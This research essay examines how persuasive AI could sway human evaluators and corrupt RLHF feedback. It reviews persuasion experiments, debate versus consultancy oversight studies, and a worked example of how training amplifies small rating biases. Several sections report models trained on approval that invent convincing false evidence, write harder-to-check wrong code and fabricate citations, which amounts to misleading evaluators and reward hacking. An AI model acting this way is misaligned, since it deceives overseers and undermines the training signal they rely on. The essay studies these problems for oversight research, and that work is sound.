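Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describes the closest test so far of whether small effects add up. Kalla, who also ran the campaign experiments with Broockman, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions in a preregistered field experiment:

- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing its purpose
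- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.36 from a single open conversation. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the conversation.

The smaller effect is probably hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 SD (the square root of 2/1,053), or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting views. The data would then be consistent with effects up to roughly 0.1 SD, which is still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

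Fading can explain only a small part of the gap. If the chatbot had made its case once a week and 81% of the effect had survived each week, eight exposures would have left a total of about 4.3 times the effect of one exposure, slightly more than half of the total without fading. An effect of 0.034 SD would then mean that each week added only about 0.008 SD, around 2% of the open conversation's effect.

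One possible reason is that the topic rarely came up. The chatbot argued only when a conversation reached the policy on its own, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails could go eight weeks without mentioning taxes or the minimum wage. In that case, we can learn little from the experiment about evaluators, whose job is to read what an AI writes on a given subject. Another possibility is that the topic came up often but the arguments were weak, since a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't spend nine minutes piling up evidence for one side. That would be much more reassuring, because it would mean hidden arguments are weak even when people read them.

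Eight weeks is also a short time for the slow part of an effect to build up. If that part has a half-life of six months, it would reach only about a fifth of its final level. But even if the whole effect grew fivefold, it would be 0.17 SD, less than half the immediate effect of one open conversation. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can't do much to change people's existing political opinions by quietly slipping arguments into everyday help.

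The open conversation had a surprisingly large effect on the two-answer question. If opinions are normally distributed, a shift of 0.36 SD can move at most about 14% of people across any dividing line, yet the reported figure is 21%. Many participants may have started close to the line, or their answers to this question may have been easier to change than their scores on the broader measure of attitudes. Evaluators also often choose between two answers, and when they find the answers nearly equal, modest persuasion can reverse many verdicts.

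Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument depends on people being free to avoid such conversations, and a developer can take that freedom away from evaluators by assigning them to read the AI's output.

### Slant that nobody asked for

Kalla built his chatbot to argue, but ordinary chatbots can lean one way without such instructions, and far more people see their answers. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports an audit by Princeton University researchers. About a week after the November 2026 US midterm elections, they had 167 people in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT political questions from their own accounts.

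Each person asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of them on and twice with it off. The repeats were needed because ChatGPT's answers vary each time, so a difference between two single answers could be chance. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer's slant from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans). Memory changed the slant by 0.16 SD more than random variation did. The change leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 SD, but that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance, and answers were not more partisan overall.

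This kind of slant would strengthen people's existing views rather than change them. In the model above, the AI's information would support their existing view, making them slightly harder for anyone else to persuade. The audit measured only answers, so it can't show whether opinions changed.

The researchers had run the same audit before the election. When participants then named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT picked a candidate as the better match in 2 of 576 answers. After the election, when they asked whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616, and most of its picks were Democrats. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but afterwards none did. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary.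 Accumulation models assume that an AI pushes the same way each time, which is doubtful for a product whose answers can change this much within weeks.

### The missing evidence from the midterms

Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion in the midterms and in foreign propaganda and found almost none. If AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest, and every campaign can buy it, we should see effects outside the experiments.

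Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the US midterms, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Campaigns had spent only about $50,000 on such ads in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Yet Republicans lost heavily, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed minds, they should have produced a late swing toward Republicans that polls partly missed.

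That argument is weaker than it looks, because the ads differed from what the experiments tested. AI-generated videos are still ads, and Coppock and colleagues had already shown that campaign ads hardly change viewers' opinions of candidates. CNA adds that many of the AI ads altered real footage or showed scenes too absurd to believe, which may have made them seem manipulative. An election result also can't show what would have happened without the ads. The midterms are therefore some evidence about AI-generated ads, but very little about conversations with AI.

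The evidence from text messages is closer to the experiments, because some campaigns used AI chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one firm, Vector Political, that trained its chatbots to imitate deep canvassing. The firm says it sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, about one for every 86 texts. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and only 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

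A simple product shows what such reply rates do to an average:

average effect on everyone targeted = share who engage × effect on those who engage

If the chatbots moved people who replied by 13 pp, as AIs did in the experiments with expert persuaders, a 1.7% reply rate would make the average effect across everyone contacted 0.22 pp. That is close to Kalla and Broockman's estimate of 0.13 pp for campaign contact just before a general election. Large effects in experiments can therefore be consistent with disappointing campaign results. The people who reply may differ from paid volunteers, and nobody has published a randomized measurement of how far these text conversations moved them.

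An AI can write a message for almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to get people to read it. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included.

Foreign propaganda also has trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. During the midterms, three groups of accounts linked to China also got most of their attention from within their own circles, according to the analysis firm Graphika.

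### Replies to the case for calm

Failed operations are easier to count than successful ones. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may not have come to light, and that people targeted by such operations have reason to keep quiet. This is a fair concern about foreign propaganda but a weak objection to the evidence as a whole, because American campaigns had good reason to publicize any method that worked.

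Another reply is that people will act on what an AI tells them, as well as report different attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The AIs tried to persuade them to support one of eight causes by signing a real petition with their name and email address, or by donating to the organization behind it. The conversations had sizeable effects on what people did, which matters because attitudes and behavior don't always change together. But the participants had again agreed to talk with an AI, so the experiments don't show who would do so unpaid. AISI also says it is unclear how far people would enter such conversations voluntarily.

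The nearest thing to a test among people who weren't paid to take part came from Reddit, where academic researchers secretly ran AI accounts in the forum r/ChangeMyView. Its members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers reported that the AI comments did substantially better than human ones at changing opinions, but their university said it wouldn't publish the findings, so the claim is hard to check. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analyzed the tactics in the comments. Even if the reported result is right, it comes from people who had asked for an argument, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

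The forum is therefore consistent with Tadepalli's explanation of why persuasion differs between experiments and the real world. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default, and because the AI can write long paragraphs. A canvasser, by contrast, first has to keep people from closing the door.

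People may not always be able to avoid AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a capable AI could target a person's allies and social media as well as the person, who "may not be able to avoid AI even if you tried". It also argues that the truth might not win out, because people have a poor record of giving up beliefs that many trusted people around them share. In the formula above, AI would then control n, the information from everywhere else, and sources that used to counteract its influence would reinforce it. Nothing in the midterms suggests that this has happened, but the argument concerns more capable systems, so results from 2026 can't settle it.

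### Evaluators can't close the door

Simon and Tadepalli's explanation for the lack of AI persuasion in the world doesn't apply to evaluators, because developers pay them to read. In the product above, the share who engage rises from 1.7% to nearly 100%, so the average effect is almost 60 times larger if the effect on each reader stays the same. The other features of easy-mode persuasion also mostly apply to evaluators.

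Evaluators could still be persuaded less than the volunteers in experiments, for two reasons. An evaluator who compares two written answers reads static text, which was about 70% as persuasive as a conversation in the British study. And the AIs in the experiments were told to persuade, whereas an AI in training is usually trying to answer a question well, or at least to score well. Its influence on opinions is then a side effect, as it was for the people who used Kalla's quiet chatbot for other purposes.

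Which of Kalla's two results applies to evaluators depends on what the AI is changing. An evaluator rating an answer is paying attention to its claims, which are argued openly, so she resembles the people who had the open conversation, where the effect was 0.36 SD. Her broader standards, such as how much detail a good answer should have, are rarely the subject of an answer. If they change at all, they probably change gradually through many small exposures, as in the condition that produced 0.034 SD. Kalla's experiment therefore gives some support to the optimist's claim that an AI can't easily reshape its evaluators' standards, but hardly any to the idea that their individual ratings are safe from its influence.

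Even the evidence for lasting standards may not apply to new evaluators. Participants in Kalla's experiment already had a view on a national policy and could hear about it from other people and the news. A new evaluator may have no firm standard for a good summary of a legal contract, and after a few weeks most of the contract summaries she has ever read may come from one AI. The AI's share of her information about such summaries would then be close to 1, and the model predicts that her idea of a normal summary would end up close to what the AI produces.

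A developer can lower an AI's share of what an evaluator sees more easily than a campaign's opponents can reach a voter. It can mix in answers from other systems, have experts write reference answers, or discuss disagreements with the evaluators. If an evaluator judges 400 answers a week from one AI, adding 100 answers by human experts would reduce the AI's share from 100% to 80%, assuming she gives each answer the same weight. Answers from other AI models would help less if developers had trained those models on similar ratings, because the models would share many of the same habits. Looking up a doubtful claim can also fail to help if the evaluator asks a chatbot, because her outside information then comes from an AI too.

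## Whether people paid to judge correctly resist better

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions on subjects such as taxes or immigration, which can't be marked right or wrong, but many of the questions evaluators judge have a right answer. If people were much harder to persuade when a question had a right answer and they were paid for giving it, experiments on political opinions would be a poor guide to how easily evaluators are persuaded.

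### A quiz with money at stake

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this with a quiz. They recruited 1,242 people online and randomly assigned them to be quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some questions were trivia, and some paired the truth with an invented option, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*. Others asked for forecasts, such as whether a stock index would rise.

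A control group of 180 took the quiz alone. Two groups of 354 discussed each question by text with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The researchers allowed Claude to lie and told it to always pretend that it was steering its partner towards the truth. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

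| Persuader | Quiz takers' accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's false arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders' did. The quiz takers lost money as a result, because they gave roughly a fifth fewer correct answers than they would have alone. Politeness is therefore a much less likely explanation here than in the experiments on opinions, where agreeing with the AI cost people nothing.

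The experiment can't show how much the reward helped, because every quiz taker could earn it. Measuring that would take another group who answered the same questions for a flat fee. We can conclude only that persuasion can still have a large effect on people who are paid to be right.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek's true arguments raised participants' accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6%, and its false ones lowered it to 57.8%. This experiment had no human persuaders of its own, so it is weaker evidence on whether the AI persuades better than people do.

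Quiz takers did become warier of Claude. On the first question, they followed it about 13 percentage points more often than others followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question. Most of the decline came from Claude's false arguments, while its true arguments stayed about as effective. After quiz takers had confidently rejected a false argument from Claude, the rate at which they followed it fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The drop may reflect that people who catch a false argument were harder to persuade all along, but Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human persuaders.

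That is encouraging for evaluators, who read many answers from the same AI. But the quiz takers had an unusually good chance to learn, because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time and many of the questions were easy. If an AI is wrong on one question in 50, and only on subjects the evaluator doesn't know, she will rarely notice the error.

Claude's style may also have helped it. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In an exploratory analysis that considered both features together, the words of certainty accounted for part of Claude's advantage, but message length did not reliably do so. The researchers only counted words and did not examine how Claude used them, so the analysis suggests but doesn't establish that these words helped Claude persuade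 people.

### When the judge can't check the answer

Quiz takers often knew something about the question. Researchers who study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, are more interested in judges who don't. They commonly compare consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. In debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

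*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the first strong evidence for debate between AIs. Human judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only their AI advisers could read. The advisers could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. Judges were right 60% of the time without an adviser, 78% with one, and 88% with two debating each other. That is close to the roughly 89% that people score on such questions when they can read the story.

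Two later experiments used questions about the real world and compared judges' answers before and after the conversation.

| Experiment | Questions | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two debating advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Unseen stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | COVID-19 claims | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Little-known science and technology | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

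The 60% in the first row comes from judges who had no adviser. The second row comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of it. These judges completed 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two. The advisers all used GPT-4o, had access to reference sources and had to cite them.

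A single adviser left average accuracy almost unchanged because its good and bad effects canceled out. Judges who started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, but judges who started out right stayed right only 49% of the time when it argued for the falsehood. That second rate was lowest, at 40%, among judges who accepted the scientific consensus, possibly because they put more trust in an adviser that cited scientific sources.

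These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. The skeptics showed no clear difference between the two arrangements.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much newer adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate significantly raised the judges' accuracy, but a single adviser did not.

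This result is uncertain. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 judges, which would give the 9-point gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy a standard error of nearly 8 points. The debate group also began 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy of 58% is not clearly better than chance.

Combining judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote within small panels of judges, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, it rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion among human judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. A developer who wants several opinions on an answer should probably collect them separately.

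Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Replacing human evaluators with AI ones therefore doesn't guarantee the same protection.

### Why the single adviser matters for training

The single adviser helped judges in the story experiment but not in the other two. Judges there knew nothing about the text, so even an adviser arguing for the wrong answer gave them some genuine quotes from it. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges already had some knowledge of the subject, and a bad adviser could talk them out of it.

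Ordinary rating work is more like consultancy than debate. Carro and colleagues use consultancy to stand in for training on human feedback because the judge hears one AI argue for its own answer. Choosing between two answers is a little more like debate, but neither answer contains corrections to the other.

Khan and colleagues also optimized advisers to persuade. They had models draft several arguments and kept the one that another model predicted a judge would find most persuasive. This selection didn't use the correct answers, so it resembled training on approval. With one adviser, stronger selection made AI judges less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. In debates, more persuasive advisers made the judges more accurate.

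They suggest the difference arose because developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness improved their arguments for wrong answers more. If so, selecting for persuasiveness will mostly help an AI when it is wrong, unless an opponent argues back. The researchers didn't repeat this test with human judges, though an adviser arguing for a wrong answer also easily misled human judges.

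Debate has limits too. Khan and colleagues warn that, without a way to verify quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that when the advisers have no private information, judges who hear a debate do not consistently do better than judges who answer directly. They also describe an experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge raised its accuracy on mathematical problems but learned to exploit its weaknesses.

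### Warnings and labels

An opposing adviser doubles the amount of text an evaluator has to read, but a warning can be just a few sentences. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively. Everyone then talked with an AI that tried to change their view, either GPT-4.1 on housing policy or Grok 4.5 on one of 15 political topics.

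The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37 to 60%). Their general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this worked no better than the general warning.

The estimate of "about half" may be too high. In Orchinik and Rand's pooled results, measured in points instead of percentages, the warning removed 2.1 points, while the average change without a warning was 8.4. That is about a quarter, similar to the 28% reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Neither fraction is exact, because the pooled figures weight the two experiments differently. The true share could also be larger, because the AI usually argued against people's starting view, so some of the 8.4 points may be extreme answers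 drifting back towards the middle rather than persuasion.

The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it covers only political attitudes. Orchinik and Rand note that a warning may work differently when an AI is changing beliefs about facts. They also want to know whether warnings make people more discerning or just more skeptical. An evaluator who was just more skeptical would also mark down correct answers. The experiments also don't show whether a warning still works after someone has seen it above every answer for a month.

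Labeling a message as AI-written does less to help people resist it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95% of people shown a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their views moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

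Earlier evidence is mixed on whether labeling text as AI-written makes it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. In another, disclosing AI authorship made little difference when the messages matched the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because of what the researchers measured, since someone can call an argument unpersuasive and still be persuaded by it. A label would add little for evaluators, who usually know that an AI wrote what they are reading.

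### Knowledge and time

The evidence on expertise is less direct. Rahman and colleagues asked judges how confident they were before any advice. A single adviser turned 41% of initially correct answers into wrong ones when the judge had low confidence, and 27% when the judge had high confidence. Confidence is a rough stand-in for knowledge, but the difference fits the weighting rule from the campaign studies, in which people who know more about a subject change their views less. With two debating advisers, the figures fell to 12% for low confidence and 13% for high confidence, so debate helped most when judges were least sure.

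Time to think doesn't seem to be enough to protect judges. Judges in that experiment spent about 11 minutes on each claim, far longer than many raters get, and a wrong adviser still overturned half of their correct judgments. But they spent much of that time talking with the adviser, and Rahman and colleagues did not vary how long they had. The sources a judge can consult probably matter more than the time she has. In the story experiment, the gap between judges without help and readers with the text was about 29 points, as large as the gain from debate.

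### From voters to evaluators

Evaluators are in some ways less vulnerable than the voters in persuasion experiments. On questions with a right answer, they have a reason to resist a weak argument, and they can learn which kinds of answer to distrust. A developer can also warn them or set up debates for them.

An evaluator with a persuasive AI may also be more accurate on average than one working alone. Using the quiz results, if the AI argues for the wrong answer on a share w of questions, then

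accuracy = 82.4 − 27.3 × w

This is higher than the 70.2% that people achieved alone as long as w is below about 45%. If the AI were wrong on one question in ten, accuracy would be nearly 80% overall but still 55% on the questions the AI got wrong. A developer who tracked only the average would see an improvement while evaluators missed more of the AI's mistakes. Actual accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong could be even lower, since an AI is more likely to be wrong on questions that people also find hard.

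Evaluators who know little about a subject are still easier to persuade than voters, as the campaign evidence suggested. The harm is also clearer, because the quiz takers and the COVID-19 judges gave up correct answers, while a voter who changes her mind about a policy has not necessarily made a mistake.

Rewards for accuracy also work only where someone knows the right answer. For tone, helpfulness or advice on a contested question, a developer has no answer key to base rewards on, and the findings on political opinion probably apply almost unchanged. A common substitute is to check whether evaluators agree, and Khan and colleagues chose their judges partly this way. But when an AI sways most of a panel, rewarding agreement penalizes the evaluators who resisted.

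## How a short-lived shift can corrupt a feedback signal

An AI can corrupt a rating even if it changes the evaluator's mind for only a few minutes. The follow-up studies measured what people still believed weeks or months after talking with an AI, but developers record a judgment minutes after the evaluator reads the answer, when any influence is strongest, and then train on that judgment.

### One rating over time

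Suppose an evaluator compares two answers that explain a tax rule equally well, but one opens with a confident summary and adds ten supporting facts. She prefers the confident one and submits her choice four minutes after opening the comparison. The immediate effect in the persuasion experiments is the best guide to her judgment at that moment, because the persuasive effect has had no time to fade.

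By the afternoon she may have forgotten most of the ten facts. If her impression fades as policy opinions did in the first British study, less than half of the shift will remain after a month. Her view recovers because she goes on reading and talking to other people, but none of that changes the choice in the developer's file. If d is the AI's influence at the moment she judges, then

error in the stored rating = d

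error in her own judgment after time t = d × retention at time t

The donation experiment worked the same way, since the charity kept the gifts after the donors' extra generosity had gone.

Ratings can also outlast the project that collected them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, trained one reward model on judgments that Khan and colleagues had gathered for their debate study, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two AIs.

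The fading of persuasion effects doesn't protect ratings, so the optimist argument has to rely here on the premise that persuasion changes beliefs only a little. How reassuring that is depends on how much training amplifies a small preference.

### How training enlarges a 60% preference

Suppose one style of presentation wins 60% of comparisons against equally good answers in a plainer style. The formula that ties scores to choices, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns this win rate into a gap between the two scores:

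gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If evaluators' impressions of the difference between two equally good answers are normally distributed, a style only has to shift those impressions by a quarter of a standard deviation to win 60% of comparisons.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the AI from moving too far from the model they started with. In a common version, training maximizes

average score − T × distance from the starting model

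Here the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a smaller T means harder optimization. The best solution multiplies the probability of each output by e^(score / T), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when training makes an unwanted trait more common. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an AI on human ratings in this way.

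With T = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of each output in the favored style, relative to the others, by e^(0.405 / 0.1), or 57.7. If the style appeared in 10% of outputs before training, its odds rise from 1:9 to 57.7:9, so it then appears in about 86% of outputs.

The example assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly and that training reaches the best solution. Shapira and colleagues note that both steps are only approximate in deployed systems. The example also assumes that the model already writes in this style some of the time, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

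The factor is still 57.7 when answers differ in quality, as long as quality varies in the same way with and without the style. Training also favors the better answers both among those with the style and among those without it. Average quality therefore rises while the style takes over, and a developer who tracks only quality sees steady progress. The style can spread even when it makes answers slightly worse. If an unaffected evaluator would prefer the plain answer 55% of the time, the style still ends up in about 46% of outputs.

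The optimist premise that beliefs move little means that the win rate is close to 50%. The table shows what happens at other win rates, starting from the same 10%.

| Comparisons the style wins | Score gap | Share of outputs after training, T = 0.1 | Share of outputs after training, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 14% | 10% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 45% | 12% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 86% | 14% |
| 70% | 0.85 | over 99% | 21% |

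The result depends heavily on T. With gentle optimization, even a 70% win rate only doubles the style's share of outputs. With hard optimization, a 55% win rate is enough to bring that share close to half. The 86% figure therefore shows how large an effect a modest preference can have, but it doesn't predict what a particular developer will see.

### Why recovery doesn't undo the change

Developers usually train in several rounds. If the next round starts from the new model and evaluators still prefer the style 60% of the time, the style's odds grow by another factor of 57.7 and its share passes 99%.

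Suppose the evaluators recover completely and become indifferent to the style. The new score gap is zero, so the next round leaves the style's share at 86%. To bring it back to 10%, evaluators would have to dislike the style as much as they once liked it, so that it lost 60% of comparisons. The developer could also retrain the original model on new ratings alone, but would need a reason to suspect the old ones.

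Selecting the best of several drafts, as in the persuasion study that used a reward model to choose replies, has a similar effect. If 10% of drafts have the style and all are otherwise equal, the chance that at least one of k drafts has it is 1 − 0.9^k, which is again about 86% for 19 drafts. The size of the gap matters only when the drafts also differ in quality, because otherwise the highest-scoring draft is chosen however small its lead.

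Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts the direction of change, using agreement with a user's mistaken belief as the trait. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As the researchers picked the top-scoring answer from larger sets of drafts, agreement became more common on those questions and rarer on the others. This supports the mechanism in the example, although it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a commercial training run.

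### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether ordinary training on approval makes an AI's mistakes harder to spot. They trained small open models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

In one task the model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct judgment or $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task the model wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

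The researchers trained the question-answering models with reward models built from human judgments. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The rule's verdicts matched a human evaluator's almost as closely as two evaluators' matched each other.

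| Task and source of the training score | Change in approval (pp) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance, since random guesses between two options would be wrong half the time. Evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the questions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training than before.

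Wen and colleagues found that the models invented evidence even before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

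As a check, the researchers trained models directly on correct answers. Accuracy improved, and when the models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. So the misleading outputs seem to have come from a flawed training score rather than from optimization itself.

### What a re-run found

The experiment's training setup had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the published code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, though the passages averaged about 5,000. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all.

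In these conditions the AI could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so arguing well was the only reliable way to score well. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original setup, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original study it had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose.

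According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend the missing information as realistic, since human evaluators with little time can't check a long source either. That reasonably describes some rating work, but the 2024 paper presents its setup as standard practice and doesn't mention these limits. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches an AI to mislead people when it could learn to be right instead.

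The evaluators' results are harder to dismiss because the evaluators did have the full passage and a reason to be accurate, yet they approved far more wrong answers after the AI was trained. The flaws explain why the AI learned to argue instead of answer, but they don't make its arguments less convincing to readers.

The re-run covered only one of the three setups. It involved no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. In the programming task, the shortened text affected only about a third of the problems, and Chandna and colleagues have not repeated that training. They don't dispute that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that the incentive matters most where the AI can't find the right answer or the reward model can't recognise it.

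Citations are one such case, because a rater with four minutes can count them but can't look them all up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, and a request for a longer answer didn't explain the whole increase.

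Naboulsi also built a scoring model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, and had no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more. But the study didn't vary the reward during training, and models that only follow instructions might also invent sources when asked for them. Fabrication also wasn't concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to fabricate would be strongest. His answer to whether fake citations come from chasing the reward is "possibly, but not proven".

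### Do the errors average out?

One evaluator's careless mistakes average out over thousands of ratings, and such mistakes weaken a preference that evaluators share without removing it. If one evaluator in five clicked at random, the style in the worked example would win 58% of comparisons instead of 60%, and training with T = 0.1 would raise the style's share of outputs to about 74% instead of 86%. Random clicking would also weaken the signal about real quality.

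Collecting more ratings doesn't remove an error that all the ratings share, as the earlier example of 10,000 evaluators showed, and it leads the reward model to learn that error with higher confidence.

Averaging removes a bias when evaluators react in opposite directions. If half of them preferred the style 70% of the time and the other half 30%, it would win half of all comparisons. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, however, most evaluators moved the same way. In the two question-answering setups, 71 to 76% made more errors after the model was trained. In programming, 90% did, but that group had only ten people.

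Biases on different questions don't cancel out either. Shapira and colleagues found score gaps that favored agreement on some questions and correction on others. Training changes the answers to each kind of question separately, so an average gap of zero would not help someone who asked a question where the mistaken answer scored higher.

A developer who knows about a shared bias can correct it. In the worked example, subtracting 0.41 from the score of every output in the favored style would hold that style's share at 10%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest change to the training result that stops a trait from spreading. The developer must identify the trait and then build a program that detects it reliably, and the model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. This would be hard for a tendency as broad as sounding more convincing than the evidence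 warrants.

### Would new raters notice?

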